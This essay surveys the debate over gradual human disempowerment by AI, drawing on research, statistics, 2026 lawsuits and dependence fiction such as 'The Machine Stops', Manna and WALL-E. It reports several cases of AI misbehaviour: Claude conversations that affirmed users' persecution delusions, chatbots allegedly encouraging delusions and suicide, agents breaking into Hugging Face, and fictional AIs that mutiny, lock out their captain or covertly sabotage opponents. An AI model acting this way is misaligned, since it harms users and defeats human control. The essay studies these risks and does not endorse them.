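The paper represents people's present influence as a number from 0 to 1, and their prospects as the probability that they will keep or regain meaningful influence. A low probability does not show that the loss is permanent, because unlikely recoveries sometimes happen. Failure to recover by a particular date does not show it either. If people had not regained their influence by 2100, Sienicki and Sienicki would want a study to report exactly that. To call the loss permanent, the study would also have to explain why no realistic way back remained.

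They also warn against leaving gradual loss out of the total risk. They divide existential outcomes into those that involve a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and those that do not:

total risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

*Q* is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome if the catastrophe happens. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10 per cent probability, *Q* is 80 per cent, and permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe has a 3 per cent probability. The total probability of an existential outcome is then (0.10 × 0.20) + 0.03 = 0.05, or 5 per cent, and someone who studied only catastrophes would miss more than half of it. These figures are made up, and the paper offers no estimates.

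### Losses of power that people reversed

People have recovered from some long losses of power. Taiwan was under martial law from 1949 to 1987. By 1980, 31 years had passed without recovery, but in 1996 Taiwan's people elected their president directly for the first time. South Koreans won the right to direct presidential elections after mass protests in 1987.

Kulveit and colleagues draw a less comforting lesson from both countries. They argue that the old regimes had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy after two generations. A government that ran on AI would not need those investments, and it might also survive the kind of failure to meet basic needs that eventually brought down earlier systems.

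Recovery can also reinforce itself. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025) simulates an uprising like the one that overthrew Tunisia's government in 2011. Once many people in the simulation have mobilised and formed new connections, it takes more fear to make them quiet again than it took to keep them quiet before. The effect is weaker when the new connections are short-lived. Tunisia's gains did not last, and President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021.

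All these rulers depended on the people they ruled. People have found it much harder to regain power where the powerful did not depend on them. European settlers in North America mostly wanted Indigenous peoples' land rather than their labour, and after centuries Indigenous nations have regained some land and self-government but not control of the continent. This fits the argument by Kulveit and colleagues well, although disease and greater numbers also favoured the settlers.

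Even so, people can have leverage that doesn't come from their labour. Indigenous nations won back some rights by persuading judges and voters descended from the settlers. Disabled people won legal protection in many countries whose economies did not depend on their work. In both cases the people in power could change their minds, and others took their positions when they died.

Whether a loss of power to AI is permanent may therefore depend on who holds the power afterwards. If a few owners or officials control the AI, as Davidson expects, their heirs might one day share power, though AI security forces would make it hard to compel them. If no person controls the AI, people would have to persuade the AI systems, and past cases of people losing and regaining power don't indicate whether that is possible.

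## Whether people would notice and resist

If people lose influence gradually, they have years in which to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that slow-erosion accounts leave out most of these objections. He focuses on Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and says that in both, society declines and hardly anyone fights back.

### Feedback in one direction

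Both accounts contain many feedback loops, and all of them make the danger worse. Engineers call this positive feedback, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the noise builds to a howl. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a warm room. Societies have negative feedback too. For example, London built its sewers after the smell of the Thames became unbearable.

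Jedlička blames the omission on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

The criticism is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider uprisings, but they expect security forces equipped with AI to prevent them. Jedlička acknowledges this but thinks their discussion of it is too brief. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether resistance would work.

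### What could redirect the slide

Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is interpretation, meaning that people act on what they believe AI is doing. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for redundancies caused by bad management may demand limits on AI.

Beliefs matter more once people organise around them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and the Writers Guild of America won rules on AI in its 2023 contract. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. But people whose income depends on AI can organise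 as well. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI companies, their employees and their suppliers, opposed by a movement of people who have lost jobs or independence.

Early decisions can also become very hard to reverse, an effect economists call lock-in. A British law of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. In the United States, which had more than twenty incompatible widths, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one become standard. Some choices about AI, such as whether companies let anyone download their models or keep them on their own servers, could last in the same way.

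Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would reach every country in the same form, because AI will probably spread unevenly. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger welfare states than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people read about it.

People may become attached to AI or rebel against it. In a study that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that offered touch and warmth but could not speak, and the robots comforted them while their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions might defend them politically. Others might feel watched and directed by an AI carer and experience what psychologists call reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat.

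Not all of these mechanisms help people keep their influence. Lock-in and attachment would make delegation harder to undo, and the loyalists would fight to continue it. There is better historical evidence that people would resist than that they would win. The Luddites, for example, resisted the power loom but did not stop it.

### The "social singularity"

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a supposed threshold after which AI rapidly transforms the world. Jedlička adds a "social singularity", a rupture in society caused by people expecting that threshold. The reaction counts only if it becomes strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so ordinary protest or delay does not qualify. Such a rupture could happen before the technology arrives.

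A prediction of catastrophe could prove false because it frightens people into preventing the catastrophe. But people could also ignore the warnings, or a government could crush any unrest and end up stronger.

Jedlička gives no dates or probabilities. He accepts that events might follow the gradual disempowerment story for a long time before an uprising that surprises everyone, as many revolutions have. His idea is hard to test because decades of calm would be compatible with it. He offers it as a way to widen the range of scenarios, and it is persuasive for that purpose, but it does not show that a gradual loss of human influence without effective opposition is unlikely.

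### Leaving the problem until later

Critics of the thesis also argue that slow change would leave time to respond. Work on coups and AI takeovers has to start early, because they might give little warning and whoever was behind them would fight any response. Gradual disempowerment would unfold over years, so people could study it as it happened, with much better evidence than anyone has now and with powerful AI to help. If everyone stood to lose, everyone would have a strong reason to look for a solution. On this view, researchers could leave most of the work until the problem appears.

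This plan requires people to recognise the danger early enough to act. In the earlier example of two crossing lines, society loses the ability to reverse course in about year 10. If people recognised the danger in year 8 and needed five years to pass and enforce new laws, they would be about three years too late.

People might also respond in the wrong way. In an interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud predicts that every politician will promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, but that none will have policies that can do it. Frustrated voters will then elect someone else, and competition will constrain the new government just as much. An AI company also has little reason to sell a model that keeps telling customers they are losing control if customers prefer one that reassures them.

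Those who hold back from automating may also fall behind, as the less automated companies do in Critch's production web. If such a company goes bankrupt, it can no longer set a good example. Competitors can sometimes agree to hold back together, as countries did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, although in that case industry found affordable substitutes.

People may also lose the means to resist. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will give states new influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to coordinate.

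In a simple model with invented numbers, people start with 100 units of influence, and automation takes away 4 units a year. Resistance wins back a fifth of the total loss each year, so the loss stops growing at 20 units, when people regain 4 units a year. If automation takes 6 units a year, the loss stops growing at 30 units.

Now suppose that resistance weakens in proportion to the influence people have lost. If the total loss is *L*, people win back each year

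0.2 × *L* × (1 − *L*/100)

This amount peaks at 5, when half the influence has gone. If automation takes 4 units a year, the loss still stops, at about 28. If it takes 6, the loss never stops. The annual loss would shrink from 6 units to 1 over about 25 years, and people could easily conclude that they were winning. After that, the annual loss would grow again.

Negative feedback can therefore save a society if it lasts, but otherwise it only delays the decline. Nobody has measured either quantity in the real world, but several kinds of evidence bear on whether people notice what they are giving up.

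### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI assistant could wrongly tell them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

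A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the study mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone. It separately looked for signs, such as regret, that the conversation had done so.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
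| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The second column of figures also covers conversations with only moderate potential. Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in about one conversation in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. It appeared in less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

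In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Other users immediately regretted sending romantic messages that Claude had written. Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Conversations with signs of regrettable actions scored well below average. Moderate or severe potential also became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. New models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems,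 or different users may have started giving ratings.

The study has other limits. It covers one company's product and models that have since been replaced. It looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person over months, and it would miss anyone who regretted something later and never told Claude. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones.

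The definition also leaves out most of what slow-erosion stories describe. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered, as would a citizen whose vote no longer mattered. The study offers some evidence that people can be misled without noticing, and even enjoy it, but none about whether they are losing influence over companies or governments.

### Why a wage share does not measure influence

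Economic statistics cover whole societies, but they have a similar gap. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share was below half.

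The American figure counts only employees' income, while broader measures of labour income also include part of what self-employed people earn. The ten-point gap between this figure and the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give for labour's long-run share is therefore not a ten-point fall. The figure also does not show how much of the decline in labour's share is due to AI, since profits can rise for many reasons.

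The share of national income paid to employees tracks one source of influence, the dependence of companies and tax authorities on people who work. A fall in that share would not measure the loss of influence overall, even if AI caused all of it. A retired teacher earns no wages but can vote, sue and own stock, and workers could receive most of a country's income under a dictatorship. A chief executive's salary also counts as employee pay, so the share could hold steady while ordinary workers lost their bargaining power. If the share kept falling while voters and unions still won concessions, that would count against the idea that influence depends mainly on being needed.

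### Attempts at an index

The proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index would measure influence more directly, by tracking how much control people lose over time. In the August 2025 interview, Duvenaud said that Deger Turan, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* and head of the forecasting platform Metaculus, was trying to create it with others. Duvenaud thought the index would be very hard to define, because its creators would have to specify what a group wants and what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

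The Gradual Disempowerment Index does not seem to have produced results yet. In July 2026 it was not among the three indexes Metaculus listed, which covered the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI by 2030, and threats to American democracy. Work on it may be continuing elsewhere.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a narrower index for culture. It combines the share of culture that people produce, the share of decisions about what to promote that people oversee, the time people spend with each other rather than with AI, and the diversity of what AI produces. Oversight counts only if a person can overrule the algorithm and does so often enough. This is a sensible precaution against oversight in name only, but overseers could meet the target by occasionally overruling good recommendations.

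*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out a more basic problem with measures of how much people use AI, which is that they don't show how much control people have. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have more control over what they build, or less. The post suggests testing whether overseers are only rubber-stamping by sending them decisions they ought to reject. One reader replied that such tests would miss institutional failures, as when an overseer spots a mistake but the organisation is too slow or too worried about liability to act.

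EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which workers did less manual operation and more supervision of automated systems. It also cites a warning by Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention.

RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* recommends tracking how many people belong to "decisive coalitions", roughly the groups whose agreement settles a decision. Suppose three managers and two AI systems approve loans by majority vote. Every majority includes at least one manager. If an AI system replaces one manager, the three AI systems can approve a loan on their own. Tracking coalitions shows where a small change like this matters, but it would miss managers who always vote as the AI recommends.

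### The backlash of 2026

People can notice or expect at least one slow change without a disaster to draw their attention to it. In a February 2026 YouGov survey that Jedlička cites, most Americans said that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country.

Legal action has mostly followed incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California sued the company in November, calling the attack a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Eight other states had sued in October over chatbots that allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted suicide (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating and has reportedly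 asked Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents and other matters (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

Other reactions fit the idea of a social singularity better, because they respond to what people expect. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies in November to stop them developing more advanced models. Their case cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always control AI in a statement from his office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is closer to the start of a takeover story than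 to slow erosion.

Some people have also resisted a slowdown in AI development. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If the claim succeeds, companies will find it harder to slow down together.

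None of these cases is mainly about people gradually losing influence. Courts usually need a victim whom a particular defendant has injured. If a company never replaces the clerks who retire, it has dismissed nobody, and no single applicant can show that AI took the job. The cases also fit Sahoo's expectation that governments will attend to visible emergencies while slower losses continue. The Writers Guild contract comes closer to a response to gradual loss, because it limited the use of AI before AI had replaced most writers. But the writers won it by striking while the studios still needed them.

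Responses to incidents could slow the erosion of human influence, for example if a court required human approval for important actions. They could also speed it up, because if lawsuits make AI systems safer and more reliable, people will have good reason to trust them with more decisions.

The events of 2026 support Jedlička against any account in which people watch without resisting. They are much weaker evidence about whether resistance can change how much institutions depend on AI, and most of the lawsuits are only weeks or months old.

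### Observations that would favour each side

The two sides expect different things to happen over the next few years:

| What to watch | If people can resist erosion | If erosion wears resistance down |
|---|---|---|
| After a scandal | New rules limit delegation and stay in force | The company fixes the fault, and delegation continues |
| Companies and countries that hold back | They stay competitive, and others copy them | They fall behind and drop their limits |
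| Strikes and protests | They win concessions even where AI could do the work | They succeed only where employers still need people |
| Overseers who receive deliberate mistakes | They catch them and can stop the decision | They approve them, or nobody acts on their objections |
| Drills without AI | People restore the service within the planned time | Recovery takes longer each year |

RAND recommends something like drills in which organisations would check whether they could return decisions to people. A hospital could run its admissions without AI for one day a year and record how long patients waited. The results would be useful even before people agreed on how to measure human influence.

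The amount of protest would be harder to interpret. Large protests could mean that people still have influence or that they have no better way to be heard. People who don't protest might be content, frightened or unaware of what they have lost.

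## Fiction about growing dependence on machines

For about 150 years, novelists have written about people who come to depend on machines. An author decides whether the characters notice and whether resistance works, so these stories are not evidence of what real people would do. But AI researchers often use them to explain the danger. The stories differ a good deal in who hands over control, what people lose and how they end.

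In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. Three chapters set out the treatise that persuaded them. The scholar who wrote it argues that machines are evolving much faster than animals and that many people already spend their lives looking after them. He warns that the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Machines cannot compete with one another, he says, so people do it for them, and nobody stops because anyone who fails to adopt the best machines falls behind.

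The treatise starts a civil war, and the winners destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. They agree on that figure only after years of argument about whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen used.

### "The Machine Stops"

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is set in a future where people live alone in small underground rooms. A single worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who gives short lectures on music from her armchair, knows several thousand people but dreads meeting any of them in person. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth and wants to see the stars from its surface.

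In Forster's "The Machine Stops", nobody in particular chose to depend on the Machine. A Central Committee announces each change, but Forster writes that it no more causes these changes than kings once caused wars. Its members hold office but have little influence. Airships still cross the sky almost empty because running them is easier than stopping them.

People have also forgotten how to repair the Machine. The engineers who understood all of it left full instructions when they died long ago, but each of their successors learned only part of them. People who know their own duties well tend to understand less of their neighbours'. A Mending Apparatus fixes whatever breaks, so hardly anyone has a reason to learn more.

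Two changes then make recovery harder. The first is the abolition of respirators, without which nobody can visit the surface. A few lecturers complain, but they soon find that they can put together a lecture on the sea from other people's lectures. The second is the return of religion. Every room contains the Book of the Machine, a manual that explains which button to press. Vashti already kissed her copy in private, but now people pray openly to the Book, the lifts or the Mending Apparatus. Those who refuse risk "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface and, as far as anyone knows, death. When Kuno tells his mother that the Machine is stopping, she thinks the idea would be impious if it were not mad.

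In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the first faults are small. Gasping sounds spoil the music, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee. Nothing improves, and people get used to each fault. Then one night the beds fail to appear, and Forster's narrator dates the collapse of humanity from this "ludicrous matter". The committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Somebody proposes that the inhabitants of Sumatra study the central power station, which is in France. Eventually communications fail, then air and light, and Vashti and Kuno die together in the ruins. Humanity will survive through the people living on the surface, some of whom Kuno has met.

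The breakdown in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" is dramatic, but people lost control of the Machine long before it. An earlier Great Rebellion failed, and the rebels' bones still lie around the exits. Years before the breakdown, Kuno says of the Machine that "we cannot make it do our will now" and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar argument, although Forster's Machine still needs people to serve it.

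Forster doesn't explain how society reached this point, but the divided knowledge and the broken Mending Apparatus explain fairly well why the Machine fails. Editor Eric's online review of *The Machine Stops* says he explains neither. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off and still be unable to manage without it. They recommend independent backups, people who retain the old skills, and rehearsals of the change-over. Forster's society abolishes its only backup, the respirators, and considers teaching people about the power station only when it is already failing.

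### Perfect servants and idle workers

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids exactly follow their inventor's instructions to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Householders sign over their property in return for free service, and the humanoids then forbid cooking, driving, sport and anything else that might cause an injury. They operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. The inventor tries and fails to destroy the computer that controls them, and Underhill, the hero, who sells robots, learns to sit still and pretend to be content. People in the story lose their freedom quickly and notice the loss, but noticing doesn't help them.

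In Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), American managers automate the factories because the workers are away at war. After the war, the jobs stay automated. People without high test scores can join the army or a public works corps, where they have enough to live on and little to do. A secret society leads an uprising and smashes machines across the city of Ilium, New York. Soon afterwards, a crowd happily gathers to mend a broken soft-drink dispenser. Unlike Forster's characters, who die because nobody can repair anything, Vonnegut's enjoy repairs so much that they begin to rebuild the system they have just destroyed.

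### "Manna"

Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, published *Manna* online in 2003. The story begins in a fast-food restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, where software called Manna, running on a personal computer, starts managing the staff. It uses data from the cash registers to predict when the bins will be full and the toilets dirty. It gives each worker instructions through a headset, one step at a time, and the worker says "OK" after each step. The fifteen-year-old narrator, Jacob, finds the job easier this way, but his father is horrified and calls him a piece of a robot.

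The Manna software spreads because it works. Staff performance and customer satisfaction nearly double. The chain saves nearly $100 million a year by dismissing more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, and another $150 million through better staffing. Its competitors have to install similar software.

Each new version of the software in Brain's story does a little more. Version 2.0 telephones workers who might be late, and version 3.0 dismisses them. Version 4.0 hires outside contractors, choosing among their bids in less than ten seconds, and compares each worker's speed with an industry average. A worker who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds over a task that averages 3 minutes 30 seconds is told they were too slow, and anyone who is slow too often loses the job. If companies keep updating an average like this, the standard becomes harder to meet. Suppose three workers take three, four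 and five minutes, so the average is four. After the slowest is dismissed, the average falls to three and a half, and the four-minute worker is now too slow.

Manna systems also exchange records, so a worker who loses one job may not find another. By this time the systems manage about half of American workers, and everyone with a headset earns the minimum wage. Hospitals begin to use the systems to direct surgeons.

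Robots with good eyesight then replace the workers. Brain remarks that nobody seems to have thought about what would happen to these people. The US government then houses them in windowless brown buildings that hold 76,800 residents each, a number later doubled with bunk beds. Elections continue, but only candidates backed by the rich can stand. Cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space, and the police arrest anyone who discusses a protest. Jacob's room-mate Burt tells him that the rich "have no need for us anymore".

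Then two women arrive with a mail-order catalogue. Jacob's father bought him two shares in the Australia Project, a society founded by an American named Eric Renson. Renson sold a billion shares at $1,000 each and spent the money on land, factories and robots. Jacob gives Burt the second share, and they leave that day.

| | America | Australia Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the robots | A small wealthy group | All residents, in equal shares |
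| What people receive | Three meals a day and a shared room of 5 by 10 feet | 1,000 credits a week for goods and housing |
| Surveillance | Cameras and microphones nearly everywhere | A log of everyone's movements and a record of their senses |
| Use of force | Robots inject people who walk too far from home | Robot referees take control of a person's muscles to prevent violence |
| Who makes the rules | The rich | All residents |

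The referees can record people's senses and control their muscles because most Australians have a computer in place of three vertebrae in the neck. Linda, one of the women, assures Jacob that users are "always in control" of the computer shortly before she explains the referees. Jacob later asks what would stop someone from turning them all into zombies. Linda, who is not an engineer, answers that the system has a stricter moral code than most people. About half the population lives entirely in virtual worlds while the implants feed and exercise their bodies. Jacob chooses a village where people build their own houses and grow their own food.

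In *Manna*, Australians delegate even more to machines than Americans do, and would find it harder to stop. Brain presents their society as a triumph because everyone owns an equal share and has a say in the rules, and because he assumes that the machines are reliably good. *Manna* is mainly a warning about the concentration of power, and gives much less reason to fear delegation itself.

Brain opens the story by calling 17 May, the day the software was installed, a pivotal moment in history. He originally gave the year as 2010, according to the text giblfiz (2003) copied into an online forum in *robotic doom?*, but the current version gives no year. That day, Jacob was only getting used to a new headset.

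### WALL-E

Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), directed by Andrew Stanton, takes place about 700 years after people left an Earth buried in rubbish. A corporation, Buy n Large, had sent them away on luxury spaceships for what it promised would be a five-year cruise. The passengers of one ship, the *Axiom*, are still on board and too weak to walk. They ride everywhere in hovering chairs and use screens to talk to people beside them. *The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)* (2022) emphasises that they have stopped noticing their surroundings.

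The ship has a captain, but an autopilot called AUTO does nearly everything except the morning announcements. A row of portraits shows the change, with each captain fatter than the last and AUTO a little closer behind him.

A robot then brings back a living plant, which proves that people can go home. AUTO tries to get rid of it. Centuries earlier, when the clean-up of Earth was failing, the head of Buy n Large secretly ordered the autopilots to take control and never return. AUTO still obeys that order, like the AI systems in Sahoo's model that keep following outdated values. Meanwhile, the captain has spent hours asking the ship's computer about farming and dancing, and has become fascinated by Earth. AUTO locks him in his quarters, but he struggles to his feet, switches AUTO to manual and takes the ship home.

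Stanton combines slow erosion with elements of a takeover story. Comfort weakens the passengers over many generations, while AUTO follows a secret order and mutinies. The mutiny gives the captain an opponent, but the switch still works after 700 years, so the passengers had never permanently lost control. Their harder problem would be growing enough food on a ruined planet without farming experience, which the film addresses in drawings during the closing credits.

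The case study criticises WALL-E, a rubbish-collecting robot, for letting emotion distract him from his work. That is a fair criticism of industrial robots, but in the film two passengers look up from their screens only because WALL-E has wandered off and bumped into them.

### "The Whispering Earring"

Scott Alexander, who later rewrote *AI 2027* for general readers, published a short story on his blog about a magical earring that gives advice (*Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, 2012). The earring first tells each new wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." Anyone who ignores this gets advice on major decisions, then on bedtimes and breakfast, and finally on individual muscle movements. The advice is always better than the wearer's own ideas. Records of 274 wearers include nobody who regretted following it, and most became rich and much loved. After their deaths, priests found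 that the parts of their brains responsible for thought had wasted away. A visitor named Kadmi Rachumion learns this, questions the earring for two hours and has it locked in a vault.

The earring never fails its wearers, who never rebel against it. Some readers saw no problem with this. One asked why it should matter who was living such a successful life, and Alexander asked whether she would swallow a worm that ate her brain and then lived her life better than she could. Another planned to wear the earring only a day or two a week and take it off whenever it recommended something without a plausible reason.

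A reader called ari_rahikkala thought the damaged brains made the story less frightening, because they gave people an obvious reason never to put the earring on. He suggested glasses that make good choices look attractive, with a knob the wearer can turn from 0 to 1. At a low setting, the glasses only protect people from junk food and dishonest salesmen. Each turn of the knob is the wearer's own choice, and it is hard to say what he or she has lost. The glasses illustrate slow erosion better than the earring does, but they provide less of a plot.

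More recently, people have read the story as a warning about AI assistants, a reading that *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* describes and disputes. One reader of the essay rejected a comparison with uploading a mind to a computer, because the earring makes better decisions than the wearer would have. *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, an online discussion, quotes Alexander as saying that the parable was instead about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself".

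### Whether popular stories need a climax

*WALL-E* reached far more people than "The Whispering Earring", and only the film has a revolt. This suggests that popular stories of dependence add a breakdown or an uprising, while those without one stay short or obscure. The other works fit less neatly:

| Work | Who hands over control | Who notices | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | Everyone who wants the best machines | A scholar, then the whole country | A successful revolt |
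| "The Machine Stops" | Nobody in particular | Kuno and a few others | A breakdown |
| "With Folded Hands" | Householders | Underhill and the inventor | A failed attack |
| *Player Piano* | Managers, during a war | Many of the unemployed | A failed revolt |
| *Manna* | Competing companies | Jacob's father, later most workers | Escape for shareholders |
| *WALL-E* | The head of a corporation | The captain | A successful revolt |
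| "The Whispering Earring" | Each wearer | Kadmi Rachumion | No change for the wearers |

Forster's story has a spectacular breakdown and is still short, at a little over 12,000 words according to *Nov. 1, 1909*. *Manna* has neither a breakdown nor a revolt, and America is no better at the end, but its author, Brain, includes a rescue. Williamson's story ends in defeat and is well known among science fiction readers. When he expanded the idea into a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), he added a band of rebels with psychic powers.

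There are also famous exceptions. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is a novel in which a comfortable, drugged society carries on as before after the one man who rejects it kills himself. Its rulers depend more on conditioning and drugs than on machines, so it is only a partial counterexample. Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) fits better, with four Machines that manage the world economy and quietly ruin the careers of people who oppose them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works this out and decides that it may be wonderful. The story is short, but it closes *I, Robot*, one of the best-known books in science fiction. The 2004 film of that name keeps the idea of a machine that controls people for their own good but turns it into a violent robot uprising.

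The pattern therefore holds better for films than for books. But whatever their subject, big-budget films usually end with a fight, and short stories usually have fewer readers than novels. A fair test would start with a long list of stories about dependence, drawn up by someone who did not know how they ended.

An added climax also matters more in some stories than in others. In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the breakdown reveals a loss of control that happened generations earlier, much like the ignored order in Christiano's example of an automated army. In *WALL-E*, the captain's revolt restores human control, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that people can always take back control once they want to. Whether they can is the point in dispute between those who fear slow erosion and those who do not.

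### How AI researchers use these stories

AI researchers mostly cite these works when they write about "enfeeblement", the loss of human abilities through reliance on machines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed Forster's story with the podcaster Sam Harris (2016). In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell warned that people could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse's *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) takes that phrase as a starting point. In a talk transcribed in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, Russell called *WALL-E* a modern version of Forster's story.

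Russell explains why the skills would disappear. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because everything would otherwise have fallen apart. He expects that effort to decline quickly once machines remove the need for it. He thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. Forster's Machine, by contrast, supplies every comfort it can. Williamson's humanoids show the danger of going too far the other way, since they also overrule people for their own good.

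Other researchers use *WALL-E* as a quick illustration. *Gnirut* (2018) considers whether people will end up fat, lazy and possibly happy, like the film's passengers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions the film in describing enfeeblement as the result of countless small decisions to delegate, each of them reasonable. According to the survey, people could also lose the ability to tell when an AI's advice is bad. Vashti has reached that point when she accepts the sighing noises as part of the music.

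In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and the computer scientist David Krueger worry that enfeebled people would mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. They want regular measurements of attention span, numeracy, memory and health to detect any decline. Nobody alive on the *Axiom* remembers people who could walk, so the passengers would need such records to see how much they had declined.

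Rousse argues that Russell's account of enfeeblement puts too much weight on lost knowledge. He thinks the greater danger is that people stop caring about anything enough to commit themselves to it. The fiction partly supports him. When Vashti flies over the Himalayas, she has the blind closed because mountains give her no ideas. The captain of the *Axiom* knows nothing about farming when he decides to go home, but he has begun to care about Earth.

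### Rivals that could not afford to stop

Forster's world has one Machine and the *Axiom* has one captain, and neither has competitors. People in both stories depend on machines because it is comfortable. A passenger who leaves the chair may be uncomfortable, but doesn't lose a job or a market to someone who stays seated. This makes the remedy look like a matter of character, and the remedy Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* is partly a culture that values autonomy and ability.

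Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, uses *WALL-E* as an illustration in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) but adds competitive pressure, which the film leaves out. He argues that as the world becomes faster and more complicated, competition may require people to hand over increasingly important decisions. The same pressure would apply to the earring in a town with two merchants. If one wore it and made better bargains every day, the other would have to wear one too or go out of business, even after learning what it does to wearers' brains.

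Some of the fiction does include this pressure. Butler described it in 1872, Vonnegut's managers automated to win a war, and it drives most of the plot of *Manna*. A restaurant chain the size of Brain's that kept its human managers would give up savings of about $250 million a year, and willpower would not make up the loss. Brain offers no remedy for America either. Eric Renson first tries to fight the spread of the system, then decides this is impossible and buys land on another continent.

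## How AI researchers write decline without a climax

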